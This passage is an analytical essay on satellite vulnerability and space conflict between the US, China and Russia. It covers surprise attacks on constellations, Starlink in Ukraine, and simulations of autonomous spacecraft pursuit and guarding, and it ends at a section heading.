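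The formula takes a government's p as given, whether or not it is accurate. A RAND study described in Breaking Defense's *Fearing US hostility, Russia could escalate early in a space conflict* (2025) found that Russia's fears of an American first strike in space were "inflated" and that its tolerance for risk was growing. Such a government could cross its threshold even if nobody was planning to attack it. Resilient satellites would help, as they would with any other cause of alarm, because they raise that threshold.

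These concepts also leave out politics. Gallagher and Sankaran argue in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that the most destabilizing effects of new space technology come much more from how each major power reacts to what it imagines the others might do than from what the technology makes possible. Two countries with identical satellites and weapons may be close to war or barely concerned with each other. The paper's example is a false alarm or collision involving American and Russian or Chinese forces, which is far more dangerous during a war in Ukraine and a dispute over Taiwan than it would be between countries that considered war unthinkable.

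## Whether a surprise attack could disable a country's satellites

American officials have feared a surprise attack on their country's satellites since at least 2001. That January, a congressional commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense the same month, called the United States "an attractive candidate" for a "Space Pearl Harbor", a phrase still used for such an attack.

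The warning signs listed in the *Report of the Commission to Assess United States National Security Space Management* (2001) were mostly accidents. When one satellite, Galaxy IV, malfunctioned in 1998, 80 percent of American pagers stopped working. In early 2000, ground station computers failed, and the United States lost all information from a number of satellites for three hours. In both cases, too much depended on a single satellite or control system. The only sign that involved an enemy was a Chinese news agency's report that China's military was working out how to defeat the United States in a high-tech, space-based war.

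People making this case today have better evidence of what Chinese strategists think. Huntington (2025) recounts in *China’s Military Space Capabilities and Implications for the United States* that they studied the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that 70 satellites had given American forces 90 percent of their strategic intelligence. A 2020 text from China's National Defense University compares control of air, sea and land to dominoes that fall once a country loses control of space. Pollpeter and colleagues write that Chinese military researchers regard space power as more usable than other kinds of force, and that Beijing may think the gains from attacking American satellites are worth the risk of escalation. Such an attack also looks less risky because satellites carry no crews.

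An essay in the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* warns that disruption in orbit could cripple American surveillance, targeting and command in a Pacific war. Huntington expects the United States and China to each feel pressure to destroy the other's counterspace weapons first if they think attack has the advantage.

In the strongest version of the argument, China would only need to slow American forces for the week or two in which its troops were crossing to Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* quotes the full study by Pollpeter and colleagues, which advises American planners to focus on denying China the advantage of a first strike. The size of that advantage would depend on how much damage China could do in the time available and what American forces could still do with damaged satellites.

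### What American forces would lose

Zachary Burdette, a political scientist at RAND, takes up those two questions in *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, published in *International Security* in 2025. He calls the first dependence, meaning how much a military's performance falls when it loses support from satellites, and the second resilience, meaning how well satellite networks keep working under attack. Dependence is determined by how good the alternatives to satellites are. Heavy use is a poor guide to it, because a military may use satellites simply because they are convenient.

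His test case is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three soldiers for each defender, China would have to land about 270,000 troops. It has 78 military transport ships built for landing troops. The main American task would be to sink those ships, followed by fighting off Chinese aircraft. American commanders might also strike targets on the mainland.

| Mission | Without satellites, American forces could use | Dependence |
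|---|---|---|
| Fighting Chinese aircraft | The fighters' own radar, radar aircraft, short-range data links | Low |
| Sinking the invasion ships | Submarines, mines, drones, Taiwanese spotters and missile batteries | Intermediate |
| Hunting mobile missile launchers on the mainland | Almost nothing, since aircraft would have to search inside China's air defenses | Very high |

The United States has come to depend more on satellites to find ships near Taiwan because China's air force has grown. It had 24 times as many fourth-generation fighters as China in 2004 but only 1.5 times as many in 2024, so its reconnaissance aircraft can no longer count on circling near Taiwan to look for ships. Geography partly makes up for this, because China's transports would have to load at known ports, cross a narrow strait and unload at one of about a dozen suitable beaches. A submarine can find and sink them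 there with its own sensors and torpedoes. RAND estimated in 2017 that two submarine patrols in the strait could sink five transports a day, which would destroy half of China's transport fleet in eight days and three-quarters in twelve. China's navy has improved since that estimate.

Burdette advises against hunting launchers at all, because China has hundreds and the United States failed to confirm the destruction of a single Iraqi Scud launcher in the 1991 Gulf War. Since China's launchers threaten American air bases and carriers, he would rely on dispersed and hardened bases, missile defenses and decoys.

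The loss he worries about most is GPS. Gunners describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle inside which half the shots land. If the misses scatter evenly around the aim point, the chance of hitting a target of radius r is:

P(hit) = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

The U.S. government lists a CEP, the radius within which half of shots land, of under 13 meters for one of its cruise missiles when it uses GPS. A 13-meter CEP gives a 92 percent chance of hitting a target 25 meters in radius. Without GPS, the missile steers by measuring its own movements, and small errors add up. If those errors widened the CEP to 50 meters, the chance would fall to 16 percent, and a commander would need to fire 14 missiles for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. In recent wargames, the United States ran through its long-range missiles quickly even with good guidance. Some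 missiles also have a seeker that finds the target near the end of the flight, which would help a good deal, but the public doesn't know how well those seekers work or how fast the guidance drifts.

Losing part of a satellite service would hurt much less than losing all of it. If half the imaging satellites were lost, the rest would still pass overhead regularly, and American forces might still find more targets than they had missiles to hit. Commanders short of satellite bandwidth could stop sending raw video and keep the channel for orders. Burdette judges that the United States depends much more on having some access to space than on having uncontested access.

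### How much an attacker could destroy

Burdette assesses each kind of Chinese attack by which satellites it can reach, how many it can hit and how quickly. A kind of attack that is nearly certain to succeed against one satellite can still fail in a campaign against many.

| Attack | What it reaches | What limits the number | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | Low orbits, after 5 to 15 minutes of flight; unproven against higher ones | One missile per shot, at perhaps $5–11 million each | At ten kills a day, almost two years for the 6,866 satellites SpaceX had in 2024 |
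| Co-orbital weapon | Higher orbits in particular | Fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites have shown suitable maneuvers | China's tug took four to six days to move one satellite |
| Jamming | Satellites or receivers in the jammer's line of sight | About eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at once | Immediate, but the effect ends when the jammer stops |
| Laser | Imaging satellites overhead | Five suspected Chinese sites, each laser hitting one target at a time | The crew has to wait for each pass |
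| Cyberattack | Possibly a whole constellation | Each operator's network needs its own break-in | Slow, unless the attacker prepared it before the war |

Large, expensive satellites in low orbit are in the most danger because they are few and missiles can easily reach them. GPS satellites and the big communications satellites in GEO fly too high for China's proven missiles, though China is probably developing one that can reach them. Missiles can also reach the large constellations in low orbit, but these have too many satellites for a surprise attack to disable.

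A surprise attack could disable a few satellites much more easily than a large constellation. Suppose an interceptor hits 70 percent of the time, which is a guess, since nobody has fired one at a satellite whose owner was trying to save it. If an attacker fires two interceptors at each of ten satellites, both miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the 20 interceptors destroy about nine satellites. Destroying half of Starlink's 11,000 satellites would take about 7,900 interceptors (5,500 / 0.7). At ten kills a day, the campaign would last a year and a half.

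Shooting down only the satellites over Taiwan would not open a lasting gap in coverage. Satellites in low orbit cross the sky over the island in minutes, so if China shot down all eleven in view, others would soon take their place. To create a lasting gap, China would have to thin out the constellation around the whole planet.

The costs also favor the satellites' owner. Based on Burdette's estimates, 7,900 interceptors would cost $40 billion to $87 billion, while replacing 5,500 Starlink satellites would cost $11 billion to $31 billion, at about $2 million to $5.6 million each including launch. Defense therefore has the advantage by Townsend's definition of the offense-defense balance. The missile price is a rough figure based on a similar Chinese ballistic missile, and Burdette allows that China might one day launch salvos of cheap interceptors from high-flying aircraft. Such an interceptor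 would have to cost about $1.4 million to break even against the cheaper Starlink model at a 70 percent hit rate.

In *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* (2025), Burdette estimated that seriously degrading Starlink, which then had about 7,600 satellites, would take at least hundreds of strikes over several months. That estimate seems low, because destroying 500 satellites would have removed less than 7 percent of the constellation.

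GPS lies between these extremes, with about 30 satellites. *Limits of the Chinese Antisatellite Threat to the United States* (Sankaran, 2014) simulated an attack on it over 72 hours. A GPS receiver is less accurate when the satellites it can see are bunched together in the sky, and engineers measure this with a number that should stay below six. Over Taiwan and the nearby Chinese coast, the number was normally below three. Removing five satellites raised it above six for five minutes. Removing six caused 95 minutes of poor accuracy, which returned at the same time each day, so American commanders could plan around it. China would have had to destroy ten or more satellites to deny GPS for a sustained period, and this would also have harmed its own GPS users.

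Sankaran also thought China couldn't carry out such an attack. Its most powerful solid-fueled missile would have reached about 15,000 km with a light payload, well short of the GPS satellites, and its larger rockets took a long time to fuel, in plain view, at a site with three launch pads. That part of the study is out of date, because China now launches far more often and may already be able to reach higher orbits. The study's argument about geometry still applies, since the GPS constellation is about the same size. China's more practical option is to jam receivers near the places it wants to protect.

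Burdette concludes that China could probably degrade but not deny American access to space in any given mission area. His conclusion assumes that the United States keeps paying for resilient constellations and for alternatives on the ground. He also cautions that the military's own large constellations are behind schedule, which leaves it dependent on private companies, and that GPS has no good commercial substitute. The United States would face the same difficulties, he warns, if it attacked China, whose satellites increased from 36 in 2010 to more than 1,000 in 2024. Almost 500 of those can help find and strike American forces.

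His study does not cover missile-warning satellites, so its reassuring result does not apply to them. A mistake about these satellites would matter most, because they are few and attacking them could raise the risk of nuclear war.

### A knockout blow or a long war

Ivan Oelrich, Paul van Hooft and Stephen Biddle argued in a 2024 article that many cheap satellites won't transform land warfare by making the battlefield transparent if armies adapt by deploying jammers and lasers on the ground. According to SIWPS's summary, *Stephen Biddle in Journal of Strategic Studies*, they expect these ground systems to keep a systematic advantage over the satellites in a long competition.

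This conflicts only partly with Burdette. An army can hide its own position by dazzling every camera that passes over it, while the constellation goes on photographing everywhere else. Burdette also expects China to hide particular places with jammers, lasers and decoys, and he recommends the same methods to the United States. The disagreement is about how often hiding would work. That depends on countermeasures such as camera shutters and filters, and antennas that ignore signals from a jammer's direction. Governments keep the performance of these countermeasures secret.

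These weapons help first-strike stability because using them early brings little advantage. A jammer is about as effective on the tenth day of a war as on the first, so a country that waits to use its jammers loses little, provided the enemy hasn't destroyed them in the meantime.

Gilbert and colleagues expect a war in orbit to be a long contest of jamming, countermeasures and replacement launches. A country that opened with a salvo of missiles would use up its interceptors early and have none for the rest of the war. To show how fast such stocks shrink, they cite reports that 12 days of fighting with Iran consumed roughly one in four of the interceptors in the upper layer of American missile defense. They propose short bursts of jamming, hacking and dazzling, timed to blind part of the enemy's targeting network during a strike.

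The weak point is replacing lost satellites. The U.S. military cut its record time from order to launch from 21 days in 2021 to 27 hours in 2023, and SpaceX has put 143 satellites into orbit on one rocket, but launch pads are few and can't be moved. Gilbert and colleagues accept that the American space industry is concentrated in a few companies, and they want launch sites spread across allied territory. An enemy willing to bomb the pads could make a long war much shorter, though Pollpeter and colleagues note that hitting a launch site on a country's own soil may be more escalatory than hitting a satellite.

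Some weapons lose value with time. A hacker's way into a network may close as soon as the operator notices it. A satellite that has spent a year drifting up to its target can attack before the target moves, but once fighting starts the target will probably dodge. If a few satellites provide a service that nothing else can supply, losing them on the first day may decide the first week of fighting. The pressure to strike first therefore remains despite the growth of large constellations, but it now comes mostly from small groups of valuable satellites and the weapons prepared against them.

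### What happened to Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest example of a large constellation being tested under attack. After the hack of Viasat's modems on the first morning of the invasion, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for help, and by mid-2022 Ukraine had more than 20,000 Starlink terminals. Russian forces tried jamming, spoofing and hacking. SpaceX usually responded with software changes, sometimes within hours, and most outages were local and short.

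Russia is still trying to disrupt Starlink, and its forces have deployed powerful jammers against the links that guide Ukraine's longer-range drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones* (2026). Such a jammer can cut off terminals in one area without affecting the network as a whole, a result that both Burdette and Oelrich's group would expect.

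A worse interruption came from the supplier. On October 14, 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones with terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connections above 160 kilometers per hour. Several operations failed. The next day the limit dropped to between 60 and 80 kilometers per hour, and a day later it rose again. Citing Western press reports, Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes the restrictions as pressure from the Trump administration during a dispute with President Volodymyr Zelensky, though it is unclear how the White House made its decisions.

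Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026) describes a later post in which Musk suggested another reason for the restrictions, fear that Russia would shoot down Starlink satellites. Both explanations could be true, and Musk had an interest in the one he offered. If he was right, Russia achieved with a threat what it had not achieved with four years of jamming, and the constellation's thousands of satellites did not protect Ukraine, because their owner decided whether to impose the restrictions.

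Ukraine's experience therefore supports the case for resilience against jamming and hacking, but it offers little evidence about missiles, because Russia has never fired one at a Starlink satellite. *Leaked Slides Show China, Russia's Plan to Destroy Starlink* (Chiu, 2026) describes proposals presented at a closed Chinese-Russian military forum, which ranged from diplomatic pressure against Starlink's expansion to physically disabling satellites. The slides are not a government plan, but the inclusion of diplomacy suggests that the presenters doubted missiles alone would be enough.

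### Attacking the ground instead

An attacker could cut off satellite service without damaging any satellites, as happened in both the Viasat hack and the three-hour blackout of 2000. Having many satellites may not protect a constellation from hacking, because the work depends on how many networks the attacker has to enter, not on how many satellites those networks control. A single operator with 11,000 satellites may be an easier target for hackers than five operators with 20 each.

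Well-defended networks are hard to break into. Burdette notes that hackers have accomplished little against SpaceX since the Viasat attack, and he thinks China's skilled hackers would have many other targets in a war. Adding satellites to one constellation doesn't protect against hacking, but relying on several companies and allied governments helps. Bombs and missiles could destroy a ground station, but Starlink satellites can route traffic by laser to another station. Such an attack would also mean striking a country's territory.

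### Rivals who depend on space, and rivals who don't

The effect of large constellations on two rivals depends on what each has to lose. If both countries rely on satellites, large constellations make each less willing to attack, because shooting at thousands of satellites would gain either side little and both would suffer from the debris and retaliation.

China and the United States are moving toward this situation. Huntington thinks China's growing dependence could make a crisis more stable, and Burdette expects it to push Beijing toward jamming, dazzling and hacking. One argument quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States, China, and Anti-Satellite Weapons* is that China may be the more dependent of the two, because it could not threaten shipping far out in the Pacific without satellites that watch the sea. Which country depends more probably varies with distance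 from China. In a war over Taiwan, the one planners worry about most, China could use nearby radars, aircraft and cables, so losing its satellites would hurt it less than the same loss would hurt the United States.

A country with few satellites may gain by striking even if it is certain that nobody will touch its own, particularly if it is losing a war to an enemy that uses space well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its expected result is 30 if nobody attacks in space but 40 if it destroys everyone's satellites in low orbit. Such a country would not be acting out of fear of a first strike, so making satellites harder to destroy with missiles would not reassure it. It might instead look for a weapon that could destroy thousands at once, and only a nuclear explosion could do that quickly. If it expected retaliation on Earth severe enough to cut its result to 10, it would again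 do better to wait.

A nuclear weapon exploded in space would damage satellites. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The radiation it left behind damaged satellites for months, including Telstar 1, which was launched a day after the explosion.

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but said it had not yet been deployed. American officials described the weapon to reporters as nuclear. President Vladimir Putin denied any intention of putting nuclear weapons in space, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations resolution that reaffirmed the ban on doing so. American officials have linked the program to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up, where radiation is strong and few other satellites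 fly. Russia says the satellite is testing electronics there. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) still described Russia as "reportedly experimenting" with a nuclear-armed satellite and traced the idea to the early Cold War. The public case rests mainly on American intelligence that outsiders can't check, and as of 2025 there was no public evidence of a warhead in orbit.

Burdette sees little sign that China is considering anything similar, and finds that Chinese military writings increasingly favor limited and selective attacks. Russia has had less to lose, because its army in Ukraine has relied heavily on ground-based communications, artillery and missiles with targets set before launch.

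Russia has begun using Rassvet, its own version of Starlink, for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). *Russia is building its own Starlink to guide drones like Shaheds* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia put 32 satellites into orbit this year to steer its drones in flight, and that Ukraine's parliament has created a Space Forces branch meant to knock them out. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would threaten Rassvet along with Starlink. But with only 32 satellites at risk against Starlink's 11,000, Russia could for now lose all of them and still come out ahead.

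## Satellites that pursue and guard on their own

A large constellation can lose satellites and keep working, but a country with three or four missile-warning satellites has to protect each one, perhaps with a guard satellite. If a weapon approached, the guard and the attacker would maneuver within a few kilometers of each other, where a delay of minutes could decide the outcome. Software that acts without waiting for commands could therefore matter a great deal. Engineers have begun to study, mostly in simulation, whether such software would help the attacker or the guard more.

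### Why the ground is too slow at close range

On July 14, 2026, the Space Force told the American company True Anomaly to chase a satellite that would try to get away. The chase was part of Victus Haze, which the U.S. Space Force (2026) describes as a demonstration of launching and operating spacecraft fast enough to answer urgent threats in orbit. True Anomaly flew the chaser, Jackal, and Rocket Lab flew the target, Puma. According to True Anomaly's *VICTUS HAZE Mission Update* (2026), Jackal's crew prepared and checked a plan in under 30 minutes, and Jackal then closed in with a 23-minute sequence of burns. Puma fired its thrusters to escape. Jackal sent its sensor data to the ground, the crew transmitted a new plan, and Jackal caught up with Puma again and photographed it.

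People on the ground planned that change of course, while software helped Jackal track Puma. They had time because Jackal was far from Puma. Jackal's orders were to come within 10 to 20 km, and it closed to about 10 km, according to Payload's *True Anomaly Chases an Evading Target*.

The same delay would matter much more at close range. A satellite thrusting at a modest 0.01 m/s² moves 50 meters off its predicted path in 100 seconds and about 1.8 km in ten minutes. A chaser 10 km away can correct for that with a new plan from the ground. A chaser that started 300 meters away and flew its old plan for ten minutes would end up more than a kilometer from the target.

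Contact with the ground is also patchy in low orbit. Relay satellites can fill the gaps, but an enemy can jam their radio links, and jamming works best from nearby. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1 km away has the same effect as one a million times more powerful at 1,000 km. *Optimal Satellite Maneuvers for Spaceborne Jamming Attacks* (2025) describes a satellite in low orbit that maneuvers to jam a neighbor's uplink. The victim could lose contact with its controllers just when it needs to move.

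Jamming is a worse problem near the Moon. *Adversarial Pursuits in Cislunar Space* (Fotiadis, Rommel et al., 2025) points out that signals from Earth arrive there so weak that even a low-power jammer can do harm. Spacecraft in these orbits rely on radio tracking from Earth to correct their navigation, so jamming also lets position errors build up on orbits that are already unstable. The paper simulates a satellite that moves away from a jammer while staying close to its planned orbit, since straying too far could end its mission.

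Time pressure is greater for the defender, which has to respond to an attack it didn't schedule. The attacker can load a sequence of maneuvers in advance and pick a moment when its own communications link is good and the defender's is not.

### Pursuit and guarding as games

Mathematicians have studied such contests since the 1950s as differential games, in which two players steer continuously toward opposite goals. In the pursuit-evasion game, the pursuer wins if it comes within a set distance of the evader, called the capture radius, before time runs out. Otherwise, the evader wins.

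In the guarding game, an attacker tries to reach a target and a guard tries to stop it. *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021) traces this game to Rufus Isaacs, who founded the field. In his version, the guard protects an area on a flat plane, and both players move at the same speed. The line of points equally far from both players divides the plane in two. The attacker can reach any point on its own side before the guard can, so the guard can win only if the whole area lies on the other side. Both players should then head for the point on the line nearest the area, where the guard catches the attacker.

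Engineers who study the orbital version call the protected satellite the lady, the attacker the bandit and the defender the guard, names that go back to a 2005 paper by I. Rusnak. In one variant, described in *Cooperative Guidance Strategy for Active Defense Spacecraft with Imperfect Information* (2022), the threatened spacecraft launches its own defender and then steers to help it destroy the interceptor before the interceptor arrives.

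Isaacs's players could turn at will and run forever. Satellites have a fixed budget of delta-v, and their orbits bend every path they take.

### How satellites move near each other

To describe a close encounter, engineers pick a reference point on a circular orbit, often the protected satellite itself, and measure everything from there. Let x be a spacecraft's height above the reference point, y its distance ahead along the orbit, and z its distance to the side. One dot over a letter means speed and two mean acceleration. If the reference point circles the Earth at an angular rate n, then:

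ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + aₓ

ÿ = −2nẋ + a_y

z̈ = −n²z + a_z

These are the Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. The astronomer G. W. Hill developed the underlying method in 1878 to describe the Moon's motion, and W. H. Clohessy and R. S. Wiltshire applied it to spacecraft rendezvous in 1960.

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| 3n²x | Carries a spacecraft above the reference point farther up, and one below it farther down |
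| 2nẏ | Lifts a spacecraft that is moving forward |
| −2nẋ | Pushes backward on a spacecraft that is climbing |
| −n²z | Pulls a spacecraft off to one side back toward the reference orbit's plane |
| aₓ, a_y, a_z | The push from the thrusters |

The 3n²x term appears because gravity weakens with height while the outward effect of circling the Earth grows. The two terms with 2n come from the Coriolis effect, which also deflects winds on the turning Earth. About 620 km up, n is 0.00108 radians per second, or one revolution in 97 minutes. At that altitude, a spacecraft 1 km above the reference point accelerates upward at 0.0035 m/s², about a third of the acceleration from a 0.01 m/s² thruster. At 300 meters above the reference point, the upward acceleration is a tenth of the thruster's, so the thrusters mostly determine the motion over a few minutes.

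Over longer times the orbital terms dominate. If a spacecraft at the reference point increases its forward speed by 1 meter per second, it gets about 440 meters ahead, but the push also raises it, and it slows as it climbs. After 20 minutes it is no longer ahead of the reference point, and after a full revolution it is 17.5 km behind.

The equations are approximations that work only near the reference point. *Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) checked them against a fuller model of gravity in 360 cases. For separations up to 600 meters, the predicted position was off by less than 16 centimeters after five minutes. At 2 km, the error reached 1.8 meters after ten minutes, which is still small compared with a target distance of 10 or 50 meters.

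Because the equations are linear, a computer can predict the effect of a series of burns with one matrix multiplication per step. Software can therefore simulate hundreds of possible maneuvers between one burn and the next.

### What decides a pursuit

*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) examines when better software changes who wins. The three Stanford researchers built a simulator and compared two ways of flying.

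The simpler method is a feedback rule, which calculates the next burn from the opponent's current position and velocity. One such rule, the intercept rule, finds the burn that would bring the spacecraft to its target in 100 seconds if the target coasted, and recalculates it every ten seconds.

The other way is to plan ahead. The main planner generates 256 possible sequences of burns for the next ten minutes and simulates each one against a forecast of what the opponent will do. It gives each sequence a cost J, which is lower the better the sequence does, and averages the sequences with these weights:

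wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

The researchers rescaled the costs and set λ to 0.1, so a sequence whose cost is lower by 0.1 gets 2.7 times the weight in the average. The spacecraft makes the first burn of the averaged sequence, and ten seconds later the planner starts again.

In the pursuit game, the two craft started 300 meters apart, about 620 km above the Earth. The pursuer could accelerate at 0.01 m/s², had 5 m/s of delta-v, and had 30 minutes to come within 10 meters of the evader. The researchers varied the evader's thrust and propellant relative to the pursuer's. This gave 90 capability settings, and they ran 128 encounters at each. They compared the best feedback rule with the best planner and counted a difference of at least 10 percentage points as meaningful.

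Against five of the six evaders, the choice between a feedback rule and a planner made a meaningful difference in at most 15 of the 90 settings. In a repeat of the experiment with 512 new encounters per setting, that maximum rose only to 17.

Propellant decided most of the encounters, and a rough calculation that ignores the orbital terms shows why. Suppose both craft have the same thrust but the evader has only 75 percent of the pursuer's propellant. Both accelerate in the same direction for 375 seconds, and the gap stays the same. Then the evader runs out, and the pursuer burns for another 125 seconds, ends up 1.25 meters per second faster and closes the gap within three minutes. If both craft had equal propellant, the gap would never close, and better steering software would not change either outcome.

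Capture rates also depended on how much propellant the two sides carried. With equal thrust and an evader carrying 75 percent as much propellant as the pursuer, the best pursuer caught 1 percent of fleeing evaders when it had enough propellant to change its speed by 1 meter per second, 84 percent at 5 meters per second, and 27 percent at 20. The rate fell at 20 because the evader could burn for 25 of the 30 minutes, which left the pursuer little time to catch up. When both sides had unlimited propellant, the best pursuer caught every fleeing evader if it had more thrust and none if it didn't.

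Planning did matter near the boundary between winning and losing. Its largest gain against a fleeing evader came when the evader had slightly more thrust than the pursuer but only 75 percent as much propellant. The planner caught 77 percent of evaders in that setting, compared with 13 percent for the best feedback rule. Elsewhere planning sometimes did harm, and in one setting the planner caught 68 percent of fleeing evaders while the intercept rule caught all of them.

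Eddy and colleagues also averaged the capture rates over 25 settings and included a third method, a tree search of the kind that computers use to play Go:

| Evader's behavior | Intercept rule | Planner | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flees at full thrust | 46% | 51% | 45% |
| Plans, forecasting a pursuer that flies straight at it | 1% | 62% | 31% |
| Plans, forecasting a smoother feedback pursuer | 27% | 42% | 32% |

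Judging by these averages, the evader in the third row was the exception among the six. It almost always escaped the intercept rule but not the planner, which didn't behave as the evader had forecast. Giving the planning evaders 16 times as many samples changed the capture rate by at most 15 percentage points, so learning how the other side's software flies may help more than a faster computer.

Iskender also concludes, using a different approach, that capability usually determines the outcome of a pursuit. He calculates every position each craft could reach by a given time. If the target can reach a place far enough from everywhere the inspector can go, it can escape whatever the inspector does. This test correctly separated captures from escapes in all 200 trials with varied conditions. His method for finding good maneuvers for both sides takes about 25 milliseconds, fast enough for an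 onboard planner.

### Why a guard gains more from planning

Eddy and colleagues set up the guarding game with the attacker 1 km from the protected satellite and the guard 200 meters from it, each in a random direction. The attacker won by coming within 50 meters of the satellite. The guard won by coming within 10 meters of the attacker first, or by keeping it out for 30 minutes. They again used 90 combinations of thrust and propellant.

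The software mattered much more here. Against the four attackers that got through most often, the best planner defended meaningfully better than the best feedback rule in 56 to 74 of the 90 settings, depending on the attacker, and was never meaningfully worse. When both sides had equal thrust and propellant and the attacker also planned ahead, a guard that only coasted succeeded in 0 percent of encounters, the best feedback guard in 1 percent and the best planning guard in 83 percent.

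The feedback guards failed because they missed the attacker. They had plenty of propellant, and an unlimited supply made no difference. Against an attacker using a feedback rule, two of them passed 35 to 40 meters from it, and the attacker reached the satellite in 77 to 79 percent of encounters. The intercept rule calculates a meeting point by assuming that the attacker is coasting, but the attacker is accelerating toward the satellite. At 0.01 m/s², it will be 50 meters from the predicted point after 100 seconds. The best planner included this acceleration in its forecast. It brought the guard within 9 meters of the attacker and used 3.5 meters per second of delta-v, less than the feedback rules did.

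Forecasting probably helps a guard so much for two reasons. The attacker has to come to the guarded satellite, so its path is easier to predict than that of an evader, which can flee in any direction. A guard also gets few chances. A pursuer that overshoots can try again while its propellant lasts, but if a guard misses, the attacker may reach the satellite before the guard can return.

The fight is also too short for a crew on the ground to direct. Allowing more than 20 minutes changed none of the results, because by then every attacker had reached the satellite, lost to the guard or run out of propellant. In July, Jackal's crew needed almost 30 minutes to prepare its first plan.

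Planning helped the attackers too. A feedback attacker with half the guard's propellant rarely reached the satellite, even when the guard did nothing, but a planning attacker with the same amount reached it in up to 91 percent of encounters. The two feedback guards described above stopped 21 to 23 percent of feedback attackers, but no feedback guard stopped more than 1 percent of planning attackers. An operator who put off improving a guard's software would therefore be in a bad position if the attacker's software improved first.

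### What sensor error does to a planner

All these figures come from runs in which each side knew the other's exact position. In some of the pursuit experiments, the craft instead relied on a sensor that left the estimated position off by an average of 3.5 meters. These runs used a matchup that either side could win, in which the two craft had equal thrust and the evader had 75 percent as much propellant as the pursuer. The planner's capture rate fell from 84 percent to 5 percent, while the intercept rule's stayed near 30 percent.

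An error that small matters because its effect grows over the length of a plan. If the estimate of the target's speed is off by 5 centimeters per second, the predicted position at the end of a ten-minute plan is off by 30 meters, three times the capture radius. Over the intercept rule's 100 seconds, the same error comes to 5 meters. The experiments fit this explanation. With perfect information, the planner caught 9 percent of fleeing evaders when it looked 90 seconds ahead and 89 percent when it looked 15 minutes ahead. With measurement noise of 1 percent of the distance, it did best when it looked three and a half minutes ahead.

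Planning remained the more robust choice when the pursuer had twice the evader's thrust. With perfect information, planners did better than feedback rules in 7 of the 9 settings where the choice of method mattered against a fleeing evader. But when all 90 pursuit settings were repeated with a narrow-angle camera on each craft, feedback rules did better in 9 of 15 such settings.

Nobody ran this test on the guarding game, so the planning guard's 83 percent assumes perfect information. A guard that must pass within 10 meters of a moving target seems at least as vulnerable to sensor error as a pursuer. Shorter plans might recover some of the loss, but the study doesn't establish how much.

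### Whether this favors the defender

Autonomy may help the defender of a single satellite more than it helps the attacker, though the evidence is narrow. Better software can let a guard win encounters it would otherwise almost always lose, but it can't save a pursuer that has too little propellant. A shift toward defense would be welcome here because attackers have their greatest advantage against a single satellite, and an effective guard would also raise its owner's strike threshold.

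The attackers in the simulation had at most twice the guard's thrust. An attacker that could quickly gain 10 meters per second would close from 1 km to 50 meters in 95 seconds, while a guard accelerating at 0.01 m/s² would move only 45 meters. Russia's Cosmos 2523 left its parent craft at nearly three times that speed. To stop such fast attackers, a guard would need to be much more powerful than the one in the study, or stationed much farther out.

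The rules of the game also make the guard look more effective than it would be, because the fight ends when it comes within 10 meters of the attacker. A real guard would then have to ram, grab or otherwise disable the attacker. Ramming would suit the planner, which tends to pass the target at speed, but grabbing requires the guard to slow down and match the attacker's motion. When the game required matched speeds from both the guard and the attacker, the planner's largest advantage over feedback guards fell from 91 percentage points to 28. The attacker, too, may not need to come within 50 meters of its target. A jammer could work from much farther away, and a missile or laser fired from the ground would not have to get past the guard.

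The simulated satellite was in low orbit, but many of the satellites most worth guarding are in GEO. The orbital terms in the equations of motion are much weaker there because the orbital rate, n, is about 15 times smaller. The crudest attacker in the study pointed itself at the satellite and fired at full thrust. It usually missed even when the guard did nothing, probably because the Coriolis effect bent its path. In GEO it would fly nearly straight and would probably hit. Simple attackers would therefore be more dangerous there, though a guard's path would also be easier to calculate.

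Each encounter also involved one attacker and one guard, so none tested several attackers arriving together. The guard was already in place, 200 meters from the satellite. An owner would have to keep a guard at every valuable satellite for years, with enough propellant in reserve to match an attacker that might never come. If the guard has to be about as capable as the attacker, protection costs at least as much as the weapon, and the attacker chooses which satellite to approach. Guards are better than no defense, but they are far from giving the defense a cost advantage.

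Eddy and colleagues hope that studies like theirs will make conflict less likely. They cite bargaining research which finds that the probability of war goes to zero if war would be costly and both sides are fully informed about each other. By this argument, operators would have no reason to fight if they could all calculate in advance who would win.

Rivals in orbit would find it harder to agree on who would win a pursuit, because the outcome in the simulations depended heavily on the guard's software. Trackers can roughly estimate how much propellant a satellite has used from its maneuvers, which might be enough for two rivals to agree, but they cannot see what software a guard is running. An attacker would put its chance of success at 99 percent if it expected a feedback guard and at 17 percent if it expected a planner. If it thought the two equally likely, it should expect to win 58 percent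 of the time. The defender could demonstrate its guard in public, but this would help the other side write software to beat it, and forecasts of the opponent's behavior made a large difference in the simulations.

### Learned policies

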